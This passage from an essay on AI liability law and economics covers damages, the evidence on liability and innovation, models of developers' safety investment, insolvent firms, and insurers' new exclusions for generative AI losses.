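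Flat awards can also exceed the harm. If a court awards €100 to each of 2 million people for a data breach that did each of them €5 of harm, the developer owes €200 million for €10 million of harm, and would be willing to spend far too much on prevention. If people have to join the claim and only one in 20 does, the developer pays €10 million, which equals the harm. Whether a country uses opt-in or opt-out claims can therefore matter as much to a developer as the size of the award.

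### What liability has done to innovation

Developers often argue that more liability would slow useful innovation, a concern the Hangzhou court shared. The evidence, mostly from American manufacturers, is mixed.

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s, using each company's spending on liability insurance to measure its liability costs. At the sample average, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. Companies appear to have responded to the risk of lawsuits by designing safer products. The effect turned negative when liability costs were very high. Because the study compared different companies in a single period, part of the relationship could run the other way, with inventive companies making newer products that cost more to insure. The result gives reason to doubt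 that every increase in liability reduces innovation, but it does not show how high liability would have to be before it reduced innovation by AI developers.

The study of medical implants is more worrying for AI, since it concerns companies that supplied a general-purpose material. Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer. Suppliers of plastics and silicone then began withdrawing from the implant market. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It left out jaw and breast implants because their own failures might have reduced demand. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which could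 more easily buy materials elsewhere. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers didn't fall noticeably.

Galasso and Luo argue that large suppliers could leave the implant market at little cost because it brought in only a small part of their revenue. The implant makers could not do without the material. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability for implants they had no part in designing or producing, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the value of any injuries prevented by safer or fewer devices.

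They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because harms are hard to predict and many companies building on a supplier's product are small enough to go bankrupt. The EU's rule on components creates a similar situation. If a start-up's health app injures people and the start-up fails, the victims can seek compensation from the model's developer, so the developer might refuse to license its model for health apps.

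The comparison is limited because DuPont sold a raw material and had told device makers that testing their implants was their job, while a model's developer decides how the model answers medical questions and can often correct it after release. Health care may also be too large a market for developers to give up, and American juries and punitive damages made the suppliers' risk greater than most European courts would. A full exemption like the 1998 one would be hard to justify for model developers because it would remove the incentive to repair the model from the company best able to do so. The directive already contains a clear defence for faults that the deployer introduced, which would address much of the same worry.

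Lawsuits against the makers of the products themselves seem to have a more temporary effect. In the 2024 study, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Companies being sued were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the affected category while litigation continued. Litigation lasted about seven years on average. The decline for competitors in the same category was about half as large. The decline did not spread to other categories, the companies patented as much as before, and new product introductions recovered from about the second year after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after litigation also had fewer reports of death and injury. The researchers caution that they did not know how many patients used each device, so part of that fall might reflect lower use.

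Seven years is a very long delay for AI, where a developer may replace a model within months. Medical device companies delayed partly because lawyers advised them not to redesign a product during a lawsuit, since claimants might use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. An AI developer that followed this advice would leave a dangerous model online. The EU directive reduces the problem by providing that a later update does not, by itself, make the earlier version defective. Injunctions and duties after notice give developers an even clearer incentive to correct a model immediately.

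### Who pays for safety when the developer supplies only the model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how liability changes what AI companies spend on safety, which nobody appears to have measured. In the paper, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety and bargains with each business over fees, and the businesses then add their own safety training. In the main version, only the businesses pay for accidents. The developer still has a reason to make its model safer, because a safer model is worth more to the businesses and the developer can charge them more for it.

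That reason may be too weak. In the running example, suppose 50 deployers share the €9 million liability. The developer's €6 million fix would save them €7.2 million in total, or €144,000 each. If bargaining lets the developer keep half of the total savings as higher fees, it would earn only €3.6 million from the fix, so it does not make it. The deployers would be better off paying for the fix jointly, but each negotiates separately and would rather the others paid. Tsoy finds the same collective action problem. A deployer can train its own copy of the model, but 50 separate repairs may cost much more than one.

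In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from deployers to the developer does not change how much the developer spends on safety. The developer raises its fees to cover the damages. If it then makes the model safer, its customers know that its costs have fallen and bargain for part of the saving, so it still keeps only a share. Adding new liability raises safety spending if that spending can reduce accidents. Liability costs that training cannot avoid only make the business less profitable.

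This shows that it doesn't always matter which company the victim sues, but the result depends on fees that closely follow liability. A developer with a public price list doesn't renegotiate with every customer after each repair, so it might keep most of the €7.2 million and make the fix. The model also assumes that whoever is liable can pay. When a deployer is insolvent, moving liability to the developer lets victims recover more in total, which increases the reward for care. Tsoy's results apply to similar businesses and to ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, not to catastrophes.

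The same reasoning applies to contracts that make deployers bear the loss. These do little harm when the deployer understands the risk, can afford it and can demand a lower price for an unsafe model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a company that could help prevent harm will invest too little in doing so if it faces no liability. It adds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for failures in each part of an AI system. That claim is too broad for the EU, which has rules for component makers and for companies that modify a product. It fairly describes England, where a supplier that owes the victim no duty and has excluded its liability to the deployer may risk only the loss of customers.

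### Companies that cannot pay

Damages deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing €50 billion of harm. The expected harm is €500 million a year, but a developer with €5 billion in assets can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is €50 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend €60 million a year on removing the danger, even though doing so would prevent €500 million a year in expected harm. A much smaller accident could exceed what a start-up can pay.

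This is a serious objection to relying on liability for very large harms. The responses Shavell lists include safety regulation, minimum assets for companies in dangerous businesses, and liability for another party with some control over the one that cannot pay. Regulation has the advantage of applying before anyone is hurt. A strict rule can also drive a company out of the market, which Tsoy's model allows for when safety requirements are very demanding. But withdrawal may be the right result if a company can stay only by leaving others to bear a risk of this size.

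Insurance can help if the insurer examines the risk. An insurer that could tell whether the developer had checked its model's doses would charge €10 million without the fix and €2 million with it, leaving aside the insurer's own costs and profit. The developer would make the fix to save €8 million. An insurer that couldn't tell would charge the same either way. If that insurer paid 70% of every claim, the fix would save the developer only €2.4 million, on the 30% the developer still had to pay.

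*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reported that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far. Insurers have since begun to exclude such losses. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes standard American exclusion forms, available since January 2026, that apply to any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. One form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that normally includes defamation. Carrier Management (2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, and S&P Global names AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American among the insurers seeking to limit their exposure. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's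 Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that governments should help build a proper market for AI insurance.

A wealthy company left uninsured by the exclusions bears all of its liability, so it has more reason to prevent accidents. A small deployer without insurance has less reason to take care because it may be unable to pay, and then its customers have to find someone else to sue. Under the EU's joint liability that could be the model's developer, while in England there might be nobody. The exclusion forms are American and optional, and specialist insurers such as Testudo are starting to sell cover for AI risks, so the gap in cover may be temporary for ordinary claims.

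The gap in insurance cover is likely to last longer for catastrophes. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The company's insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours strict liability for a narrow group of catastrophic accidents, with the developer as the only liable company and a limit on how much it owes. Nuclear operators in many countries work under similar rules. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, and a single liable company knows that it has to buy the cover. But losses above the limit would fall on victims or taxpayers, and the developer would have no financial reason to prevent those losses unless a regulator required it to.
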